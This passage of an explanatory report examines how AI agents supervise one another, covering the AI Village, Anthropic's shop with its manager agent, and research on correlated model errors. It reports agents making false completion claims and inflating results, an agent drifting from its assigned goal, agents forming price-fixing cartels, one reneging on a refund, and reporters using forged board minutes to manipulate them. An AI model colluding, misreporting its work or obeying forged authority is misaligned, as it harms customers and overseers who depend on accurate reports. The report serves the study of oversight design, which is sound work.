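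The distinction matters to someone supervising a group of agents mainly when choosing what to monitor. A monitor that searched the agents' reasoning for plans to lie could have caught the 64 cases, but it would have missed the Heifer emails. Comparing those emails with the charity's reply would have shown that they were false, whatever the agents intended.

### The leftover pipeline

The poverty campaign also left the agents with software that took up their time for weeks. In October they had built a pipeline that automatically converted a spreadsheet of benefit programs into structured data for their website. One line of its YAML settings file needed two more spaces of indentation, which affects meaning in YAML. The agents spent all of October 31, the last day of the goal, trying to add them. AI Digest records seven attempts to upload the correction and six access tokens created by o3 that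 came out cut short. The error was still there when the deadline passed.

On November 17 the organizers gave the agents a new goal, to start blogs on Substack and join discussions with other bloggers. The agents set up their blogs, but according to AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) they then spent nine days debugging the pipeline's workflow on GitHub, a service for storing and publishing code. They eventually decided that they were working in "divergent realities", where the same files and web pages looked different to different agents.

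This was partly true, since each agent has its own computer and cannot see files on the others. But in October the agents had also looked at the wrong version of the code and pasted truncated text, and either error can make one page appear to have two states. According to the timeline's summary of that month, they rarely asked whether they were using their tools correctly.

o3, which had led the hunt for the contact list, was behind this effort too. A member of the project's online forum for spectators explained that it had been doing its own thing and had somehow lured other agents into helping. Its memory file, which AI Digest displays, gave its role as "DevOps custodian" and "divergence cartographer" for the pipeline, and one of its missions was to preserve proof of the divergence. An agent that reads such a file at the start of a session learns that the pipeline is its job. Nothing on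 the file's list of missions concerned blogging.

### A real reply that an agent disowned

On November 26 a reader commented on Claude Opus 4.5's blog, asking why the Village was spending the week on the pipeline when its goal was to blog, and what the code did. The agents had not asked these questions. The reader also asked whether a model trained to follow instructions might be too gullible for long tasks among other agents. Opus 4.5 had joined the Village the day before and had been keeping to the blogging goal better than most of the other agents.

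The next morning Opus 4.5 posted a reply and mentioned the comment in the chat. Sonnet 4.5 then said it would answer the comment, as though the reader had left it on Sonnet 4.5's own blog. The Claude agents often confuse which of them has done what. At 10:54 Sonnet 4.5 reported that it had searched all four of its posts and found no such comment. It called this the fourth "false completion" of the day, meaning a task that an agent reports as finished but never did.

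Opus 4.5 correctly pointed out that the comment would be on its own blog, not Sonnet 4.5's. This explained the failed search, but the agent still doubted that its reply existed and set out to check. It clicked a Substack icon with a "1" beside it, which opened an empty box for a new reply. Opus 4.5 took the empty box to mean that it had never replied, and it reported a confirmed hallucination to the group. It then posted a second reply, opened the main page of the blog post and found both replies there.

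Opus 4.5 did not remember writing the reply, and an agent in that position cannot tell an action it has forgotten from one it never took. The group's experience with false completions made things worse. Sonnet 4.5 had already counted three that morning, so a fourth seemed likely, and one agent disowned something real because of a category the group used to catch hallucinations.

The agents were too credulous in October, whereas here Opus 4.5 doubted its own work too much. Both times, an Opus model deferred to a firm announcement from Sonnet 4.5 despite having better evidence. The Village had only one copy of each model, so nobody can say whether this is a habit of these models or a coincidence. Measuring how often agents give way required the controlled experiments of 2026, which planted false memories on purpose. The episode does suggest that telling agents to be more sceptical is poor protection,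 since Opus 4.5 was sceptical but looked at the wrong page.

Seeing both replies did not fully correct the error. Opus 4.5 published a blog post on gullibility that still described its first reply as a hallucination, although it added that an earlier version of itself had replied. Opus 4.1 mistook itself for Opus 4.5 and wrote its own post answering the reader. Then another reader commented that Opus 4.5 had not hallucinated, and at 12:01 p.m. the agent told the group that both replies were real.

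## The manager agent in Anthropic's shop, 2025

o3 named itself leader of the AI Village, and the other agents were free to ignore it. Anthropic tried a formal hierarchy in its office shop in 2025. It gave Claudius, the agent that ran the shop, a manager that could set targets and turn down requests, and the manager was another agent.

Claudius had lost money running the shop alone. Anthropic reports that customers persuaded it over Slack to give them discount codes, and that it gave away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Its largest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. After an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

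Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, the founders of Andon Labs, said on Latent Space's podcast *Reality* that they added a manager because Claudius tended to say yes when customers asked for free items, as a model trained to be a helpful assistant will. They created this second agent to watch over Claudius and prompted it very strongly to put profit first. In a video transcribed by Learning Library, the project's team also mentions division of labour.

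### Targets, approvals and a private channel

The manager's name was Seymour Cash. According to Anthropic, it had a tool for setting measurable targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the agents, where the two also discussed strategy. In one message, Seymour told Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision and to keep margins at 50% or higher. If a customer wanted special terms, Claudius was supposed to ask Seymour.

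The same message set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and listed revenue so far as $2,649.20 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25. The gap was actually $12,350.80.

Anthropic also added Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise with its own tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes an Anthropic diagram with Seymour above both Claudius and Clothius.

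The agents respected this order. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a deployment, almost certainly this shop, in which two operations agents worked under a CEO agent. Over several months, Andon Labs saw no case in which an operations agent tried to overrule or get around the CEO. Any failure of supervision therefore had to come from the manager's decisions or from what the agents told each other beforehand.

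### What an approval rate leaves out

After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. Seymour also denied more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but Anthropic found that Seymour approved about eight times as many.

That looks like a rubber stamp, but the rate also depends on what Claudius chose to ask for. If it only passed on good cases, such as a refund for an order that never arrived, a competent manager would have approved nearly all of them. Suppose there were 900 requests, of which Seymour denied 100, and suppose, in its favour, that every denial was correct. The number of bad requests that got through could still be anything from none to several hundred:

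| Requests that deserved a denial | Bad requests approved | Share of bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 300 | 200 | 33% |
| 500 | 400 | 20% |

Anthropic's figures are consistent with every row. To find out which row is closest to the truth, someone would have to judge a sample of the requests without seeing Seymour's decisions, then compare those judgments with the decisions. This would still miss the requests that Claudius never made. Claudius may have turned down more customers itself once it needed permission, which would be a benefit of having a manager that doesn't show up in the denials.

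Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic points out that both give up the revenue entirely, whereas a discount reduces or eliminates the profit on an item. Part of the increase may have been legitimate, because Claudius had a new tool for collecting payment before it placed an order, and customers who pay in advance are owed a refund if the order falls through. Anthropic published multiples rather than amounts, so it is unclear how much of the money saved on discounts was lost to refunds and credits.

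At one of Andon Labs' machines, an agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. Andon Labs put the loss at $49,000.

According to Backlund, Seymour began by strictly protecting the margins when handling approvals. Claudius would typically answer that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour would agree to make an exception. After more back and forth, the two agents would end up with the same view.

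In these exchanges, Seymour learned about the customer from Claudius, which the customer had already persuaded. Claudius passed on the reasons for an exception, but Seymour may not have seen how long the customer had pushed before Claudius gave in. A manager that looked up the order, the cost of the item and the customer's earlier discounts could have checked the story against those records.

### The onion contract

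Seymour sometimes dealt with customers directly, and it could make a bad idea worse. Anthropic recounts that a product engineer asked Claudius about a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent saw a problem. Seymour looked up two wholesalers and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, then settle the difference between the market price and $0.65 a pound with the shop.

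Seymour had found prices between $0.50 and $0.80 a pound. At $0.80 the shop would have owed the engineer $60, and at $0.50 the engineer would have owed the shop $60. On average the shop could expect to earn nothing, although Seymour had told Claudius not to accept a margin under 50%. The engineer had asked about buying onions, but Seymour's version of the deal was a bet on their price. Seymour also suggested using the same arrangement for other bulk goods.

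Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Seymour cancelled the plan and apologized after that one message, so the agents could evidently recognize the problem once somebody named it. Seymour had researched onion prices, which Claudius could also have done, but neither agent had asked whether the contract was legal. The project's team says in the video that it had underestimated how bad the agents were at noticing that something was strange.

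### Praise through the night

Claudius and Seymour also talked in their private channel when they had nothing to decide. Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Seymour celebrated a run of 12 hours and 47 minutes in which the business had supposedly gone from nothing to $527 and an infinite pipeline across four continents. Claudius called this the pinnacle of achievement and repeated the four continents in a list of results, along with 27 notes recording the journey.

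The shop had locations on two continents, in San Francisco, New York and London. It is hard to say whether either agent would have acted on the claim, because little of the conversation was about business. But this is a plain case of error reinforcement, in which the manager made an inflated statement and the agent under it repeated the statement back as a confirmed result.

Andon Labs gives a milder example. After a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, an operations agent wrote that the idea could bring in more than $500 a month at no risk, and that it was starting to research it. The CEO agent replied that $500 a month at no risk amounted to an "empire transformation", dropping the word "could" before anyone had spoken to the gym. The doubt disappeared in one reply, whereas agents in the Village took several rounds of consolidation to lose one.

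Andon Labs found that agents often used their most grandiose language with each other, and that these messages were consistently wordier and less professional than those to customers. An agent could also escalate on its own, as the CEO agent did when Andon Labs' staff were slow to process some manual refunds. It filled its reasoning with talk of a nuclear payment apocalypse and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks. In extreme cases, according to the report, agents became so convinced of an emergency that they stopped using their tools efficiently.

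Petersson's explanation is that after a few hours the agents' context windows contain mostly their own messages. With no customers or stock figures to respond to, they fall back on their training as helpful assistants and encourage each other indefinitely. This is a hypothesis, but it fits an earlier observation by Anthropic. The system card for its Claude 4 models, which reports how they behave in tests, describes a "spiritual bliss attractor state". The podcast's hosts recall that the tests behind it left two Claude models to talk to each other at length. If Petersson is right, the nightly talks had little to do with rank, and any two Claude agents with a shared channel and no work might have done the same.

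Anthropic eventually stopped the manager's overnight conversations, in which it congratulated its subordinate, by prompting the manager more aggressively. A narrower channel might have prevented them, such as a form that gave the manager the cost, the price and the reason for an exception and let it answer only yes or no.

### The forged board minutes

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claudius in charge of a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Joanna Stern, the columnist who looked after the machine, wrote an account that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. In the first week Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had no manager. Reporters got it to cut every price to zero.

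The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5 and came with Seymour, which announced that it had stopped the free promotion. For a while Claudius rejected requests for lower prices and special items. Then Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, showed Claudius a PDF stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun. She also gave it forged board minutes stating that the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales.

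Claudius passed this on to Seymour. Stern, who could read the agents' private channel, reports that Seymour reacted badly, discussed the board's decision with Claudius and accepted it. Everything in the machine was free again.

Claudius took the forged minutes to its manager, as an approval rule requires, but the rule still failed because Seymour had no better way to judge them than Claudius had. Seymour discussed them with Claudius. Andon Labs, which had set up the business, could have said whether a board existed. If the minutes were genuine, Seymour no longer had the authority to reject them, so it had a reason to give way if it took them at all seriously.

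Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have failed because its context window had filled up, making it more likely to lose track of its goals and priorities. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that ran the experiment, added that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions the public uses. A full context window could explain why Claudius took the minutes seriously, but it explains why Seymour accepted them only if the manager's window was similarly full. Giving a fresh copy of Seymour only its instructions and the minutes would have helped to test this. If the copy had also accepted them, the fault would lie with the model or the prompt.

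The newsroom does not show what a manager adds either, because the second version had a newer model as well as a manager, and by then the reporters had a week of practice.

### One model in two roles

Anthropic concluded that pressure from the CEO, Seymour, "wasn't much help, and might even have been a hindrance". It explained that Seymour shared many of Claudius's deficiencies and blind spots, which made sense because both agents ran on the same model. The company had warned of such parallel errors after the first phase.

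The explanation covers two kinds of failure with different remedies. In the onion case, both agents missed a legal question that a manager built on another company's model might have caught. The approvals look like a shared disposition to please, which Anthropic blames on training for helpfulness. Other developers also train their models to be helpful, so a different model might not have made Seymour any stricter.

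Andon Labs had tried to change the disposition with a prompt that put profit above everything else. The prompt apparently worked at the start of a discussion but became less effective as the discussion went on. Anthropic does not report testing a manager that ran on a different model, so its explanation is plausible but untested.

Anthropic considered Clothius, apparently another copy of Claude, a more successful addition than the manager, partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's. Clothius made T-shirts and stress balls, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks. Sharing a model did no obvious harm in that arrangement, but it was a problem for the manager, whose job was to notice what Claudius had missed.

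Andon Labs also used oversight agents that read short, overlapping stretches of the shop agents' messages and reported clear misbehaviour as it happened. The shop agents could not persuade the oversight agents, which took no part in the conversation, but the oversight agents often saw too little context to tell whether a statement was true. Andon Labs therefore also periodically exported the history in long chunks and had a reasoning model search it for problems.

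Simple questions from people outside the loop sometimes helped. During a "Happy Hour" at one machine, an agent offered everything for $1, including special orders, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck. When someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent worked out that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 in revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. Andon Labs found that such reminders about profit and feasibility worked well against the steady flow of customer requests. Seymour had instructions to give such reminders, but in the exchanges Backlund describes, it ended up agreeing with Claudius.

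### Required checks, tools and the missing comparison

Anthropic considered one of the most effective changes to be a prompt telling Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic said it had rediscovered that "bureaucracy matters", because procedures and checklists act as a kind of institutional memory.

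To support the procedure, Claudius got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for an item. Claudius could now see that a price was below cost before agreeing to it. Anthropic still did not let it pay suppliers directly, so a person had to approve every purchase.

The checklist and the manager, Seymour, both made Claudius stop before it committed the shop to something. The checklist's answers came from sources such as a supplier's website, which does not change its price because Claudius describes a sympathetic customer, whereas Seymour often changed its answer.

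The business did become profitable. The Decoder, describing Anthropic's chart of weekly results, reports sharp losses in April and May 2025 and consistent weekly profits from October onwards. But Anthropic had changed many things in the meantime:

- Claudius moved from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5.
- It got new instructions and tools along with its manager, and Clothius took over merchandise.
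- The shop added a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London.
- Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to earn money on some of the tungsten cubes.
- Anthropic's staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

Any of these changes could have reduced discounts or raised profits, and Anthropic credits better prompts and less insistent customers with part of the improvement. It also acknowledges that the two phases were not cleanly separated, because the team kept adjusting the system throughout. The 80% fall in discounts therefore reflects all the changes together. Some of it may also come from the approval rule rather than the agent that applied it, since having to ask anybody makes a discount less convenient.

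The timing is weak evidence that the manager did not make the shop profitable. By late August, the operations agents had worked under a CEO agent for months, and Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular intervention by its staff. Steady profits began in October, so whatever turned the business around probably came after the manager. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started making money in spite of its CEO.

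To isolate the manager's effect, Anthropic would have had to compare two shops with the same model, tools, prompts and kind of customer, only one of which had a manager. Anthropic had shops in three cities and could have tried this, but it reported profits for all locations combined.

### Newer managers and larger shops, 2026

By the spring of 2026, when Backlund and Petersson recorded the podcast, Claudius and Seymour were running on the latest Sonnet model. Backlund said that they divided the work quite well. Seymour handled new projects, such as a mystery box that it wanted to sell, while Claudius answered the daily requests. Claudius also quoted prices that were too low less often, so it needed less checking. Much of the improvement came from Claudius getting better at its job and from giving Seymour its own work, which had also made Clothius useful.

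The new arrangement brought a different kind of mistake. The agents could now buy things on Amazon themselves, and Seymour once told Claudius not to order an item because Seymour would order it. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message until the checkout was finished. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had not followed its orders. Neither agent held a false belief for long, but an instruction in a chat channel does not stop an action already under way. In 2025 a person would have had to approve the purchase. Backlund admitted that Andon Labs had not explored different arrangements of agents enough and had only intuitions about what worked, mostly from earlier models.

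Andon Labs has since moved on to shops and cafés with human employees. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how a lead agent acts as chief executive of each business, with sub-agents for procurement, customer communication and logistics. The lead agent at Andon Market in San Francisco is Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and responsibility for two human employees.

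The published mistakes of these lead agents mostly concern their own records and plans. Luna lost track of its scheduling tool, began keeping the rota in its own notes and left the store closed at weekends, explaining that the team needed a rest. When it checked the tool, it found that it had scheduled people to work. In August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy it had written and forgotten (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). At the Stockholm café, the agent Mona ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. When the staff told her so, she proposed a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode (Andon Labs' own account, quoted in Willison, 2026).

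Human staff caught the mistake in the café, and none of these accounts describes a sub-agent correcting a lead agent. Such corrections may have happened but gone unreported because they don't make good stories. Andon Labs has published no counts of requests, approvals and denials for these businesses to compare with Seymour's.

About 25 Fortune journalists tried to fool Vendo, a newer Andon Labs agent, and it rejected a request that one of them supported with a forged letter on hotel letterhead. The journalists had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, however, so the agent may have objected to the goods rather than the letter. Vendo also lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then hurriedly ordered everything the night before the event.

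Accounts of how well the businesses do also differ. Petersson told Lichtenberg that he doubted humans could run the Anthropic vending machine much better than the agent. The store appears to be doing badly. The news site SFGate visited it in September 2026, and the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarizes the visit as finding no customers, nothing useful and fast losses.

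Andon Labs also runs simulations in which several agents compete. In the Arena mode of its Vending-Bench test, each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location, and the agents can write to one another. Futurism reports that Claude formed a price-fixing cartel in this mode. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Twelve runs per model are too few to be sure of the difference. Fable 5 also dealt with the other agents much more than Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude.

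These agents still reach agreements that a good supervisor would stop, but they no longer give the shop's money away. Andon Labs built Seymour to restrain an overly generous shopkeeper, and Seymour's targets were revenue and sales made without a loss. In another simulated run, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for a faulty product, then decided not to pay it because every dollar mattered. A manager that looked only at Seymour's targets would have had no reason to object.

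## Why a second reviewer helps in human organizations and can fail among agents

Anthropic was referring to the checklists in its shop, not the manager agent, when it concluded that "bureaucracy matters". Human firms use checklists too, but they also rely heavily on checks by a second person. When a company buys paper, one employee might place the order, another sign for the delivery, and a third compare the order, the delivery slip and the supplier's invoice before paying. The third employee can spot an inflated invoice without being cleverer or more careful than the others, because the employee who counted the boxes had never seen the invoice.

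A second reviewer is therefore most useful when it fails on different cases from the worker.

### What gets past a reviewer

Suppose a worker gets a share p of cases wrong, and a reviewer would miss a mistake on a share q of cases. If the two failures are independent, a mistake gets past both people in pq of all cases. If p and q are both 20%, that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

The correlation r measures how closely the failures coincide. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they fall on exactly the same cases. By definition, r is the excess of joint failures over pq, divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)). Rearranging this gives the share of all cases in which a mistake gets past both:

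pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

With p = q = 0.2, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16r.

| Correlation r | Cases in which a mistake gets past both | Share of the worker's mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The reviewer fails on one case in five in every row, so testing the reviewer alone would give the same score for each. The difference between rows appears only when the reviewer's failures are compared with the worker's mistakes.

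A better reviewer limits the damage that correlated errors can do. If the reviewer's error rate q is 5%, both can be wrong on at most 5% of cases, however correlated their errors are. If the worker's error rate p is 20%, the correlation r cannot exceed 0.46, because the reviewer is right on most of the cases the worker gets wrong.

### Why more votes may not help

A group that distrusts one reviewer can add more and take a vote. A theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, seems to support this. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives its modern form: if voters are independent and each is right more often than chance, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. On yes-or-no questions, if three voters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the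 time. With nine such voters, it is right 98% of the time.

The theorem works because independent voters make mistakes on different cases, so the others can outvote them. If all the voters misread the same 10% of cases, the vote on those cases is unanimous and wrong, and the majority's accuracy cannot exceed 90% even with a thousand voters.

Copies of one model can make the same errors without seeing one another's answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of quantities. A model's repeated answers to a question varied independently around its average answer, but that average was often wrong. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Voting cancels out the variation between answers but doesn't correct the error in the average.

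Adding copies can even make the result worse. If a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 40% of the time, a majority of nine copies will be right only 27% of the time. The majority tends to match the model's most frequent answer, which in this case is wrong.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) expresses the loss from correlated votes as an effective number of independent votes, N/(1+(N−1)r), where N is the number of votes and r is the correlation between them. It credits the underlying result to Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992). With r = 0.5, nine votes are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more votes never raises the effective number above two. The paper found correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among samples from the same model.

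### Hierarchies and polyarchies

A reviewer who can block bad work will also block some good work. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In their "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if a lower level and then a higher level accept it. In a "polyarchy", evaluators decide separately and one acceptance is enough. For example, an entrepreneur whose bank refuses a loan can try another bank.

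Suppose two independent evaluators each accept a good project 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. In a hierarchy, where both must accept a project, a good one passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a bad one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In a polyarchy, where one acceptance is enough, the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.36.

| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
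|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 400 | 100 |
| Polyarchy of two | 480 | 180 |
| Hierarchy of two, independent | 320 | 20 |
| Hierarchy of two, r = 0.5 | 360 | 60 |
| Hierarchy of two, r = 1 | 400 | 100 |

The hierarchy approves 80 fewer bad projects than one evaluator does, but also 80 fewer good ones. If a bad project costs as much as a good one earns, all these arrangements earn the same. If a bad project costs twice as much, the independent hierarchy earns 280 units, against 200 for one evaluator and 120 for the polyarchy. If it costs half as much, the polyarchy earns the most.

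As the correlation between the two levels rises, both the benefit and the drawback of the second level shrink. At r = 1, the higher level accepts exactly what the lower level accepted, so the firm pays two evaluators to make the same decisions one would make. The office shop had a two-level hierarchy, with a manager that approved about eight requests for every one it denied.

Repeated requests also weaken a hierarchy. Two independent levels of review together accept a bad request 4% of the time, but a customer who asks ten times has a 34% chance of success if each decision is independent. Human staff usually remember refusing someone, but an agent may not, or it may treat the tenth request as evidence of how much the customer needs a discount.

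### How often different models make the same mistake

So it matters how large r is between real models. The 60% agreement on wrong answers mentioned earlier came from 71 models answering four-option questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also covers 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options. When two models were both wrong there, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the analysis controlled for company and architecture.

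Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, so the models a firm would prefer as reviewers tend to share the most mistakes. Both analyses used multiple-choice tests, but agents do much of their work in free text.

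*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the formula's r directly. Nine models from seven developers answered 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Across pairs of models, r averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. With r = 0.39 in the example above, an error gets past both worker and reviewer in about 10% of cases instead of 4%, and the reviewer catches only about half of the worker's mistakes.

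Kohli calculated that the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would have been expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors. Using models from different companies hardly lowered it, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

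Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence, since the answer key was a majority opinion. But the correlation was also high, at 0.44, on a different task with fixed correct answers.

The pattern is similar in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

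The highest error correlation between models from different developers was in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of three older models on 568 questions about future events, once the outcomes were known, and found an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. Part of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both sensibly give an event a 30% chance will share a large error if it happens. The human range also comes from another study with different questions, so the comparison is suggestive rather than exact.

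Kohli tried to make the human comparison fairer by drawing panels of ten from the pooled answers of the 100 people. Those panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies an r of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The test favors people because their own majority defined the correct answers. Even so, the estimate suggests people also share mistakes, though much less than these models did.

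### Reviewing somebody else's finished work

Most of the evidence suggests that two models that answer the same question wrongly don't reliably catch each other's mistakes, even though checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding one.

Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark written answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen 41%. A likely reason is that a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

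*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on code. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 finished implementations without knowing which model had written them. Half of the implementations were wrong, and the reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while three strict ones from OpenAI rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The largest gap between any model's rejection rates for wrong and correct code was 15 percentage points. Replacing a lenient reviewer with a strict one mostly produced the trade-off Sah and Stiglitz describe, blocking more bad work but also more good work.

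These were hard cases because each author had tested its code and declared it finished, so it had probably already fixed the mistakes it could recognize. That leaves less for any reviewer that thinks like the author to find. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that a second pass by the same model improved drafts by GPT-5.5 but added little to drafts by Claude Opus 4.7. Opus took more than twice as long on each task, and the paper suggests that it may have used the time to catch most of what a reviewer could find. As workers check themselves more carefully, the mistakes that remain are increasingly ones that a copy would also miss.

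### How human reviewers fail together

People working separately can also make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote decides the output. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), the human-written versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult or misread the specification in the same way, without copying one another.

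The psychologist Irving Janis described a different failure in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He argued that the wish to agree can suppress criticism in a close-knit group. One of his cases was the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, when President Kennedy's advisers approved a landing in Cuba that collapsed within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, one of the advisers, had objected in writing but said little in the meetings. Janis contrasted this with the Cuban missile crisis a year later, when Kennedy split his advisers into subgroups, brought in outsiders and stayed away from some discussions. Later researchers found only mixed support for the theory.

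Janis's remedies draw out doubts that somebody already has. They would have helped with Schlesinger, but they would help less when two copies of a model overlook the same question. Claudius and its manager did this when neither asked whether an onion contract was legal.

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on a US Navy ship and asked how a crew settles on one wrong interpretation of events. He simulated crew members as small networks interpreting the same evidence. When the networks influenced one another strongly from the start, they quickly agreed, and the group could then resist contrary evidence more stubbornly than one member alone. When they examined the evidence separately before communicating, more than one interpretation survived. These results come from a simulation rather than real accidents, but the first condition resembles the AI Village, where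 agents usually see a claim and their colleagues' agreement with it in the same chat.

The ship's navigators also had a check that did not depend on discussion. Sailors took bearings on three landmarks, and the navigators drew a line on the chart for each bearing. The lines formed a small triangle if the readings agreed and a large one if something was wrong, regardless of what anyone on the bridge believed.

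The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a formal hierarchy that failed. NASA put each space shuttle flight through a four-level readiness review. On earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and reported this up the chain, and the next review started from that judgment. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their data, the company's managers withdrew the advice, and the officials at the top of the chain never heard of the objection. The shuttle broke up soon after launch, killing all seven people on board.

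Four levels of review gave much less protection than four independent reviews would have, because each level relied largely on material the level below had prepared. An agent that approves work based on another agent's summary has much the same problem.

### Safeguards that agents usually lack

In a human organization, a clerk paying for a paper order has a delivery slip from someone else. Supervising agents often have only the worker's account, or a chat that all the agents share. A supervisor needs to get evidence such as a supplier's price or a charity's reply directly from the source, and should ideally reach a view before reading the worker's conclusion. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes Song's earlier pilot, in which a verifier and a director could see the previous stage's conclusions and always agreed. The pilot was small and has not been peer-reviewed, but its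 design is common.

Personal liability gives a human reviewer a reason to refuse approval even when refusing is awkward. An accountant who signs false accounts can lose a licence, and an engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can end up in court. An agent has no career or savings to lose. The company that deploys it may be liable, which gives the company's staff a reason to check the agent but does not make the agent stricter when it reviews other agents' work. Liability does not always make people refuse either, as the Challenger decision shows.

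People also remember who was wrong before. A colleague who invented a customer list last spring will be asked to show the next one. In the Village, o3 went on drawing other agents into its projects for months after the search for the mailing list. The agents had memory files but did not keep a reliable record of whose claims had proved true. Software outside the agents could keep this record, for example by showing next to each new claim how many of the author's earlier claims had proved true.

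### Safeguards that agents could have

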